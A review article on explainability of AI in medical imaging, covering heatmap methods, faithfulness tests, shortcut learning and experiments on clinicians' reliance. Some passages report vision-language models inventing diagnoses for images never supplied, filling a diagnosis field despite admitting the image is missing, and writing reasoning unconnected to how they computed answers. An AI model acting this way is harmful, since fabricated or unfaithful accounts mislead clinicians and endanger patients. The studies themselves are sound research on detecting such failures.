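Some of the difference probably comes from wording. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as the ability to understand every step an algorithm takes, and few busy doctors would insist on that. The clinicians in their study liked a coloured overlay that showed which part of the ECG mattered. People also readily agree that explanations are important. Leonard and colleagues asked the 52 sites without machine-learning tools why they had none. Of these, 36 agreed that a lack of skilled resources was a reason, 29 blamed missing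 or poor data, and only 19 thought the models' explanations were underdeveloped.

The ECG readers' condition that the software be accurate is also demanding. They described their current programs as "wildly inaccurate", and some had learned during training to ignore them. One junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a machine reported a serious type of heart attack that the doctor couldn't see on the trace. A low error rate would have made such a false alarm less likely, but the doctor still couldn't have used it to determine whether this particular alarm was false. Marking the part of the trace that triggered the warning might have helped.

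One of the HIV clinicians would look at an explanation mainly when the software's output differed from her own view of the patient, and didn't think she would click for more if the two matched. Wu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern but quote only her in support. Similarly, in Cooper and colleagues' study of a different task, 11 of the 20 interviewees would feel comfortable trusting a suggestion that fitted their usual practice. Checking only the disagreements saves time, but it can't catch a mistake that the clinician and the software both make.

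Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. The evidence is slight, since only two of their 14 participants mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations, and the quotation they give comes from a senior nurse talking about her juniors. Some of the Dutch clinicians worried that doctors who train with these tools will be less critical of them. If both are right, the people who most need explanations may also be the least able to notice a bad one.

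### What to show for an outline, a referral and a drug

None of these studies included people who check organ outlines or act on retinal referrals, so the first two columns below are inferred from how those tools work and fail. The third column is based on the interviews about Janet's antidepressant and the experience with Watson.

| | Organ outline | Urgent retinal referral | Drug recommendation |
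|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Where the training outlines divide organs that have no visible border, and where errors tend to occur | Which scanners the software supports, which diagnoses count as urgent, and how often its urgent referrals are right | What the ranking comes from, such as trial results or the opinions of a few specialists |
| With each result | Places where the software was unsure of the edge | The finding behind the referral, the slices that show it, and a warning if the scan is poor | The alternatives, their benefits and side effects, and any facts about the patient that the software lacked |
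| Next step | Redraw the line | Which clinic, how soon, and what to tell the patient | Compare the options with the patient |

Clinicians' lists of needs differ mainly because some outputs are much easier to check than others. An oncologist can see and correct a wrong outline on a scan, so with each result she needs little more than an indication of where the outline may be wrong.

An optometrist can look for the fluid that led to an urgent referral, but she needs the referral rule and the test results to judge whether it makes the case urgent. She also has to tell the patient something that day. She could fairly say that the scan shows possible fluid and that a specialist should look at it within days, but not that the patient has wet macular degeneration.

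A doctor choosing a drug has no image to check, so she needs evidence from other patients and enough detail to judge whether they resembled hers. The patient also has to take part in this decision, unlike in marking the edge of the brainstem on a scan, because patients often have preferences about side effects, such as whether they would rather risk nausea or weight gain.

### Putting the facts on one page

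Much of what clinicians want to know about a tool is the same for every patient, so developers could write it down once. In 2020, a team at Duke University proposed a one-page "model facts" label, with a sepsis prediction model as its example. The label gives the model's name and version, what it predicts, the patients developers tested it on and how well it performed. It also includes directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a similar, earlier proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for machine learning in general.

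A label like this would answer most of the questions the pathologists and the Dutch clinicians raised. It could also prevent some simple mistakes, perhaps including those of the Moorfields optometrists who mistook harmless traces on the tissue map for disease. But clinicians can't learn from a fixed label that today's scan is blurred or that this patient's kidneys are failing. The label also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or the hospital buys a new scanner.

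There is little evidence about whether clinicians read such pages or make better decisions afterwards. Leonard and colleagues showed respondents a three-and-a-half-minute video about the main ideas in AI, and the number who felt they understood deep learning rose from 21 to 37 out of 65. A short introduction can therefore make people more confident, but nobody tested what they had learned. Writing an introduction can also help developers. One team preparing training material for a tool that grades prostate cancer learned so much about what its users needed that it made fundamental changes to the model.

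### Wanting an explanation and using it well

Interviews and surveys record what people like, which may not be what helps them. Rahman and colleagues showed participants alerts with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the methods gave different main reasons for the same alert. This didn't trouble the participants much as long as the alert was right, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But the researchers had deliberately chosen alerts that were right. On a ward, staff don't yet know whether an alert is right, and a plausible but wrong explanation could lead them to treat the wrong problem.

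Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people about AI diagnoses from X-rays. They call the participants physicians, although 15% were medical students. Of the 33, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. Participants rated eight kinds of explanation, and no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also saw one correct and one false diagnosis for each kind. Across all kinds, half the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

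That figure doesn't mean half of all AI errors would get past doctors in a hospital. Half the diagnoses in the survey were false by design, and only about one in eight participants was a radiologist, so some participants would probably have misread the X-rays without any software. Still, the participants said they wanted explanations, and the explanations did not reliably protect them from false diagnoses.

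The participants' preferences partly matched their diagnostic accuracy. They rated heatmaps below no explanation for understandability, speed and practical use, and they also made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. Their favourite format was a box drawn around the suspicious area with a written report, which scored 4.18 for understandability. Even with this format, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The researchers had made the example by adding a report to an X-ray from a public collection, so its high ratings reflect how it presented the information and don't show whether such an explanation would be faithful to a model.

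## How explanations are made and whether they are true to the model

Most explanations come from a calculation that developers add to a finished model, and these explanations can mislead even when the model's output is right. Since 2018 researchers have tested whether explanations match how the model produced its output, and many popular methods have failed. Some newer models write out step-by-step explanations in fluent English, which are easier to read than a heatmap but no more certain to match how the model produced its output.

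*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of AI for detecting disease in scans and found that heatmaps and similar methods were still the most common way to explain a model's output. No radiologist or other specialist had evaluated most of the heatmaps.

### Three ways to draw a heatmap

The mathematics that adjusts a network's weights during training can also show how a slight change in each pixel would affect the score:

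E = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the score, x is the brightness of a pixel, and E is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. Software calculates E for every pixel and colours those with the largest values, so the clinician sees the X-ray with coloured dots scattered over it.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the network's score is 3x₁ + x₂. If the first pixel is black (0) and the second has brightness 10, the score is 10, all of it from the second pixel. But the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the heatmap highlights the pixel that contributed nothing. The heatmap correctly shows which pixel would change the score most if it got brighter, but a radiologist probably wants to know where the score came from.

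Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness gives 0 and 10, which is the answer she wants. A refinement called integrated gradients starts from a blank image and fades in the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. If the blank image is black, a black pixel gets no credit, because its brightness doesn't change. This is a problem for X-rays, where air looks dark and a dark area can be a sign of a collapsed lung.

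Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for ordinary photographs, works with larger features than single pixels. The later layers of an image network produce feature maps, which are coarse grids with high numbers wherever the network has detected some feature. The software works out how much each map matters by averaging the gradient over its squares:

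αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

It then adds up the maps, weighted by these averages, and replaces any negative total with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the score for the disease, Aₖ is one of the maps, Aₖ(i,j) is the number in row i and column j of that map, and Z is the number of squares. Suppose there are two maps with four squares each (a semicolon separates the rows), and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2:

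A₁ = [1, 0; 0, 2]

A₂ = [0, 3; 1, 0]

0.5A₁ − 0.2A₂ = [0.5, −0.6; −0.2, 1]

heatmap = [0.5, 0; 0, 1]

The clinician sees a bright patch at the bottom right and a fainter one at the top left. The heatmap leaves the top right square blank because its value of −0.6 counted against the disease, even though it was further from zero than the 0.5 at the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other categories, such as a dog in a picture that also shows a cat. That makes sense for photographs, but a radiologist deciding whether to dismiss a flag might want to see which areas counted against the disease.

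The grid is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was 14 squares by 14. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be 2.5 cm wide, so the heatmap could not outline a 1 cm nodule. Software usually blurs the squares together, which hides how coarse the grid is. It often also scales the colours so that the highest value in each image is red. X-rays with nodule scores of 0.02 and 0.91 can then have equally vivid patches.

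Occlusion is simpler. The software covers one patch of the image with grey, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. If covering a patch at the top of the right lung lowers the nodule score from 0.91 to 0.40, that patch gets a value of 0.51. After covering every patch in turn, the software colours the image by these values.

Covering each patch of an image with a grey square and measuring the change in the model's score is a direct experiment on the model, so it is easier to trust than a gradient, but a grid of 16 by 16 patches takes 256 runs. It can also miss duplicate evidence. If a patient has two nodules and either is enough for a high score, covering one changes the score little, so neither stands out on the heatmap. The training images probably contained no grey squares, so the score may also change because of the square itself.

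### Similar cases, named signs and altered images

Some explanations show the clinician similar past cases. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it calculates a score, and software can store these lists for thousands of past cases. For a new patient, the software finds the stored lists closest to the patient's and shows the images they came from, with their diagnoses. A radiologist might see five old X-rays, four of them from people with confirmed cancer. She can judge whether they look like her patient's X-ray, but the network may have matched them on something other than the features she is comparing, such as the make of scanner.

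Prototype models score a new image by comparing parts of it with small patches of training images, which the network selects as prototypes during training. The score is a weighted sum of how closely the parts resemble the prototypes. The clinician sees, for example, that the edge of a mass resembles the edge of a known cancer and how much that resemblance added to the score. These comparisons do produce the score, but the network may not measure resemblance the way she does. Two patches may match in brightness when she assumes they match in shape.

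Concept-based models estimate signs that doctors have names for, then calculate the diagnosis from those signs alone. A model for knee arthritis might score bone spurs and joint narrowing. The Moorfields tissue map is based on a similar idea. The clinician can see the estimated signs, and in some designs she can correct one and see how the diagnosis changes. Developers need doctors to label every sign in the training images, which is expensive.

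A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to differ for the model to reach a different result. A separate network edits the scan as little as possible until the model's score crosses the threshold, and the clinician compares the two versions. If the heart in the edited X-ray is smaller and everything else is the same, the size of the heart probably affected the score. This is more informative than a heatmap over the heart, but the editing network may also alter other things.

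Confidence estimates don't explain an output, but they can help a clinician decide when to look again. In a common method called Monte Carlo dropout, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the image, and repeats this perhaps 20 times. Scores that stay between 0.88 and 0.93 suggest the output is stable, while scores from 0.35 to 0.95 suggest that a person should check the image carefully. Only one or two of the 24 studies in Fahad and colleagues' review measured uncertainty. A narrow range doesn't guarantee that the output is right, because a network that relies on a hospital's marker will probably rely on it in every run.

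### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test of heatmaps. If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers.

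Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without any training.

Randomising the model's top layers scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for and against the answer, but the shape of a bird was still visible in the heatmap. This is because the method multiplies gradients by pixel brightness, which carries the original picture into the result. In a clinic, a crisp outline of a tumour could appear for the same reason and would be very persuasive.

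Failing this test counts against a method more than passing counts in its favor, because a heatmap of random dots that changed every time would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that even a failure can depend on the task. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, heatmaps from trained and random networks may look alike because there is little besides the bird to highlight.

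Chest X-rays are full of structures, so heatmap methods should be tested on medical images specifically. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). Five failed the random-weights test on pneumothorax, and two failed it on pneumonia.

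Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability by training the same kind of network again and comparing the heatmaps for the same X-rays. Most methods were less consistent than networks trained to locate the disease. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's tests. Poor repeatability is a practical problem because a software update could move the coloured patch when nothing about the patient has changed. But it doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, since two networks with the same accuracy may use different evidence.

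### Comparing heatmaps with experts' markings

Another test is whether the heatmap covers the area that a radiologist would mark. Arun and colleagues scored this on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best heatmap scored 0.22 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.40 for a network trained to outline it. For pneumonia, the scores were 0.52 and 0.60. A developer who wants to show a radiologist where the disease is would therefore do better to train a network to locate it.

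*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them were significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from the coarse grid of Grad-CAM's heatmaps.

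These results are discouraging for using heatmaps to locate disease, but overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner and score zero, while a useless one that always highlights the lungs would score well. A low score can therefore result from an unfaithful heatmap or from a model that relies on something other than the disease.

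Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They asked six vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, whether a finding was present, and kept only the questions a model answered correctly. Then they used an image editor to remove the finding from the area experts had marked, and kept the cases in which the model changed its answer. Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the cases in which the answer stayed the same. In the remaining 3,940 cases, they had good evidence that the marked area produced the answer, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

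They scored each method by dividing the area that the heatmap and the experts' box had in common by the total area that the two covered. The scores below are averages over the six models for three collections of X-rays:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
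| Occlusion | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

Gradient-weighted attention scored 39% by highlighting almost everything. It covered 99.9% of the marked area, but most of what it highlighted lay outside that area. Adjusting the cut-off for what counted as highlighted raised the scores of integrated gradients and occlusion, but each still averaged only about 26%.

MedFocus, the team's own method, applies occlusion to anatomical structures. It finds 11 structures, such as the heart and each lung, blacks them out singly or in certain groups, and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. The clinician sees a box around the most important structure and its name, which is easier to use than a heatmap. The comparison somewhat favours MedFocus, because the benchmark and the method both remove part of the image and check how the answer changes. Even so, its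 result of 15% on one collection is still poor.

Very few cases passed all the filters. One general model gave correct answers that depended on the marked area for only 2.3% of the questions. Imperfect editing probably explains part of this, but the low rate also suggests that models often reach correct answers without depending on the area an expert would point to.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested attention heatmaps, which show how much weight a language model gives each patch of an image as it produces its answer. Many people take these weights to show which parts of the image the model uses. The researchers covered each patch in turn, recorded the effect on the answer and compared that effect with the patch's attention weight.

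If attention showed which patches mattered, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer would be close to 1. For three versions of Google's medical model MedGemma, it was between −0.05 and −0.17 on one collection of X-rays and about +0.06 on another, so the heatmaps contained almost no information about which patches affected the answer. LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of +0.14, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so its attention to the image hardly mattered.

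Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that heatmaps can do better, because those from two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same kinds of tests. This is true only in a weak sense. Grad-CAM heatmaps from one of these classifiers beat shuffled heatmaps, so they contained some information, but their brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in only 37.5% of cases, and only about 21% of their colour was inside it. The language models' best heatmaps did about as well on these measures.

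### Which shortcuts a heatmap can expose

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a shortcut. The researchers trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Recognising the hospital would therefore help a network predict pneumonia, and a network could identify the hospital with more than 99.9% accuracy.

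The researchers measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Ranking patients only by hospital achieved 0.86. The pneumonia network achieved 0.93 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.82 at a third hospital system in Indiana, where that shortcut didn't help.

Heatmaps partly exposed the problem. For the network that identified the hospital, they were especially strong in the corners of the X-rays, where staff place a metal letter to mark the patient's left or right side. The letter is obviously unrelated to pneumonia, but many other parts of the image also helped to identify the hospital, presumably through differences in the machines and how they process images. A heatmap can therefore cover the lungs and look sensible even when the network is relying on signs of which hospital took the X-ray.

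The same thing happened on a larger scale in the first year of COVID-19. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so networks could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that networks trained on such data were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted lettering and the edges of the picture. The researchers also trained networks to make uninfected X-rays resemble infected ones, and vice versa. These networks altered the lettering and borders as well as the lungs.

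A heatmap shows only where the model was sensitive. It can therefore expose a shortcut located where no disease could be, if somebody examines enough heatmaps to notice the pattern, but not one that overlaps the disease. For example, many people with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air, by the time of a later X-ray. A network could learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. Its heatmaps would highlight the correct side of the chest, but the network would miss untreated patients, who most need help.

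Developers can find this fault by editing the drain out of some images, or by measuring the network's accuracy on patients without drains. The second method is easier and needs no explanation of the model.

### Reasoning written by the model

A vision-language model can also produce explanations in prose. It generates text one piece at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the text so far, and developers can train it to write a page of reasoning before its answer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by the chip company NVIDIA did this.

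Radiologists read 100 X-rays while thinking aloud. A language model then rewrote about 100,000 hospital reports in the same style, and the team trained its model to reproduce the rewritten reports. In the paper's example, the language model expanded a short report of a collapsed lung and a chest tube into a long narration, adding that the windpipe was open and the ribs had no fractures. The original report mentioned neither. A model trained on such text learns to write that it has checked the ribs, whether or not anything in its computation corresponds to checking them.

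For the next stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each X-ray, and the training program rewarded the better ones:

reward = (findings on both lists ÷ findings on either list) × format + length penalty

The two lists are the model's findings and the correct findings. If the correct list is "enlarged heart" and "fluid" and the model's is "enlarged heart" and "pneumonia", the first term is 1/3. The format term is 1 if the layout is right and 0 if it isn't, and the penalty subtracts up to 1 point if the answer is too short. The formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true.

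The team added the length penalty because the model otherwise learned to cut its reasoning short as soon as its list was correct. If the model can get the list right without most of the text, much of that text probably contributes little to the answer and is there for the reader's benefit.

Two experienced radiologists tried the model on ten X-rays. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its written reasoning about 4.5 for correctness on the main findings and 4.7 for avoiding unsupported statements, although it reported a tube wrongly in one case. Reporting an abnormal X-ray took about 2.5 minutes with the model's full text and 5.5 without. But the radiologists had already read each X-ray twice before seeing the reasoning, and the model also gave them a finished report to paste in, so the time saved can't be attributed to the reasoning. Their ratings show that the reasoning mostly agreed with what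 they saw in the X-rays, but they don't show how the model reached its answers.

In their later paper on CT scans, *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) caution against assuming that generated reasoning reveals the model's internal computation. With its reasoning switched off, the new model ranked chest scans by the likelihood of each abnormality as well as the best of the other systems they listed, so it evidently doesn't need to write any reasoning to do this.

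Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) took reasoning written by two medical models, altered one clinical detail, such as "right" to "left", and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they inserted the altered text as if the model had just written it, the answer changed to match in 74% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 62% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered very few answers, so the models were responding to the medical content.

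This is better than critics of generated reasoning might expect, but in a quarter to two-fifths of cases the answer did not follow the text. Both models were least likely to follow changes between left and right, which is worrying when a surgeon may act on the answer. The result also depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers gave LLaVA-Med the same text as outside evidence, its answer followed the text in only 33% of cases. Even when a model's answer follows altered text, this shows only that the text can affect the answer, and the text may still have little to do with the image.

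Models can fluently describe a medical image they were never given. For *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers told Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they had attached a scan when they hadn't, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that leading models describe such missing images more than 60% of the time. Small changes in wording can have a large effect. Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of runs when the request mentioned a "skin mole" but refused every time when it mentioned a "skin lesion".

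In one condition in *Hearsay*, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with prose acknowledging that the image was missing, but Claude still filled in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that copied only that field would record a disease that the model's prose gave no grounds for. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, an older and smaller model, which was asked what a dark area of bleeding implied about the age of the bleeding. With a blank image, the model answered that the bleeding was old, and with an unrelated picture, that it was very recent.

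A radiologist can still use written reasoning as a list of claims to check against the image. She can check a claim that there is fluid at the base of the left lung, for example, without knowing whether it influenced the model's answer. *S-Chain* (2025) describes training models to mark regions of the image first and then base their reasoning on them, which should make such claims quicker to check.

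### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks medicine should stop trying to explain black-box models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. Even if nine out of ten explanations are right, a doctor can't tell which ones are wrong. Rudin wants developers to build models whose calculations people can follow, and she disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate.

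*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) takes the common view that the trade-off between performance and transparency is fundamental, because simple models such as decision trees often can't handle the detail in a scan. This argument is fair for a decision tree that works directly on pixels, but less persuasive for prototype and concept-based models, which use a large network to process the image and keep only the last step simple.

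In the few direct comparisons in medical imaging, interpretable models were about as accurate as black-box ones, which supports Rudin. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from signs such as bone spurs, with about the same average error as a standard network. In *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography*, Barnett and colleagues (2021), a team that included Rudin, found that their prototype model for breast X-rays classified the edges of a mass no less accurately than a black-box network trained on the same data. The Moorfields model, too, was as accurate with its tissue map as without it.

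This is encouraging, but doctors already had good names for the relevant signs in all three tasks. The models are also only partly interpretable. A doctor can see that a score for bone spurs raised the grade of arthritis, but the network that produced the score is still a black box and could rely on a shortcut. The scores may also carry hidden information. If a network learns to give slightly higher spur scores to X-rays from one hospital, the last step can use that difference, and a doctor who sees 0.64 instead of 0.62 won't notice.

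If a concept-based model is as accurate as a black box for a particular task, a hospital has good reason to prefer it, because a doctor can check the signs it detects against the scan. Concept-based models aren't an option for tasks such as using RETFound to detect diseases elsewhere in the body from eye scans, because doctors can't label signs that nobody has identified yet.

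## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads the clinician to make a better decision. Experiments have found fairly consistently that clinicians do better when a model is right and much worse when it is wrong, and that adding an explanation usually changes their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Some explanations also make people accept the model's output faster, whether or not it is right.

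### How to test an explanation

A common but poor way to test heatmaps is to have radiologists read scans without them and then read the same scans with them. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a test of this kind with three radiologists and 912 CT images. With the heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster, but they had already seen every image once. A heatmap over a tumour also shows what the model found, so the gain may have come from the model's answer rather than the explanation.

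A better experiment compares clinicians working alone, clinicians who see the model's output, and clinicians who see the output with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two conditions. Researchers should assign clinicians to conditions at random, or have each clinician work under all three in varying order so that practice doesn't favour one.

Studies of explanations also need to show clinicians some wrong outputs. If the model is always right, an explanation that merely persuades people will appear to make them more accurate. A good model makes few mistakes, so researchers usually plant some, as the OSAIRIS team did with its outlines. Including bad explanations also helps. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers randomly shuffled the reasons in some of the explanations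 they showed to doctors choosing insulin doses, without telling the doctors. If shuffled reasons change decisions as much as real ones do, doctors are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Researchers must also know which outputs are wrong, which can be hard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students checked 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a model that displayed Grad-CAM heatmaps. The model raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, judged by the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays again and found 23 of them too uncertain to call either way. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. A study of clinicians would have the same problem if it used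 the same labels.

### Measuring reliance

For decisions that end in a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Nicolson and colleagues used weight of advice in an experiment where sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 150 days, sees the model's estimate of 170, and changes hers to 164. Her weight of advice is 14/20, or 0.7. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

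This doesn't show whether she was wise to move, which depends on the true age. If it is 168 days, the model was closer than she was, so following it was appropriate reliance, and staying at 150 would have been under-reliance. If it is 152 days, she was closer, and moving towards the model was over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues counted how often each of these happened. Their count is rather crude, because it treats a sonographer who moves one day towards the model the same as one who adopts its answer.

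When the decision is a diagnosis, researchers can count how often people switch to the model's answer after first giving a different one. Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) first disagreed with the software in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 395 of those. They were right 96% of the time when they switched and 32% of the time when they didn't, so they would have done better to rely on this model more. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, warns of such unjustified refusals, known as algorithm aversion, as well as of automation bias.

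Both measures require the clinician to give an answer before seeing the model's output. Otherwise, researchers can't tell a clinician who was misled by the model from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

### When the model is biased

One of the largest experiments with clinicians took place in 13 American states in 2022 and early 2023. Researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

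Each clinician judged two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers made the predictions systematically biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Standard predictions | Biased predictions |
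|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| With explanations | +4.4 | −9.1 |

Without explanations, one biased prediction did as much harm as about four standard predictions did good. With explanations, the ratio fell to about two to one. That improvement would be worthwhile, but it may be due to chance. Explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by only 2.3 points, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out that explanations give moderate protection, but they don't come close to cancelling the harm, since even a 7.2-point reduction is well short of the 11.3 points needed.

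The patients were descriptions in a survey, so the clinicians could not examine them or order another test. The clinicians also had no time to learn which mistakes the model tended to make. Someone who used it for months might notice that it kept overdiagnosing pneumonia in the same sort of patient.

### Boxes and example X-rays

Also in 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. It recruited 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight X-rays with advice from ChestAId, a program the researchers had invented. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

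One group of physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the suggestion. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. The researchers call these local and global explanations, although a single example X-ray shows little about how a model works in general. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example X-rays |
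|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The advice was right in three-quarters of cases, so overall accuracy was about:

boxes: 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5%

example X-rays: 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 = 70.5%

Boxes come out five points ahead. The same sum gives a rough idea of what would happen with a better or worse model, if physicians kept responding to its advice in the same way:

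| Model is right in | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 85.9% | 79.4% |
| 75% of cases | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% of cases | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| 25% of cases | 40.9% | 40.9% |

The advantage of boxes shrinks as the model gets worse, but it disappears only when the model is right in only 25% of cases, and no hospital would use such a model. More concerning, physicians' accuracy with boxes falls by 17 points when the model's accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. Physicians who see boxes also do slightly worse than a model with 90% accuracy would alone. In practice, people might notice a poor model and ignore it, so the lower rows are probably too pessimistic.

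The difference under wrong advice, 23.6% versus 26.1%, was not statistically significant, and each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Every group received explanations, so boxes may have helped the physicians or example X-rays may have hindered them. Every group also received advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes under wrong advice the physicians would have made anyway.

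Boxes helped, as one would expect, since they show a doctor where to look and she can then check for herself. When the program correctly suggested a broken rib, which is easy to overlook, 64% of physicians shown a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown another patient's broken rib.

Physicians also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with a box than when it came with a second X-ray, and they agreed with it sooner whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without checking it. That may be true, but a box also takes less time to look at than a second X-ray. Physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful, so a survey about usefulness would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

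The program also displayed a confidence figure, which the researchers had picked at random between 65% and 94%, regardless of whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example X-rays only if the figure was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suspect that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the less expert doctors. But they had also drawn tighter boxes at high confidence, so the figure itself may not have caused the difference.

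### Sonographers, neurosurgeons and non-radiologists

In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. They waited at least a day between stages. The explanation showed parts of the image beside similar parts of training images, with heatmaps. The average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with explanations, but the improvement from adding explanations could easily be due to chance.

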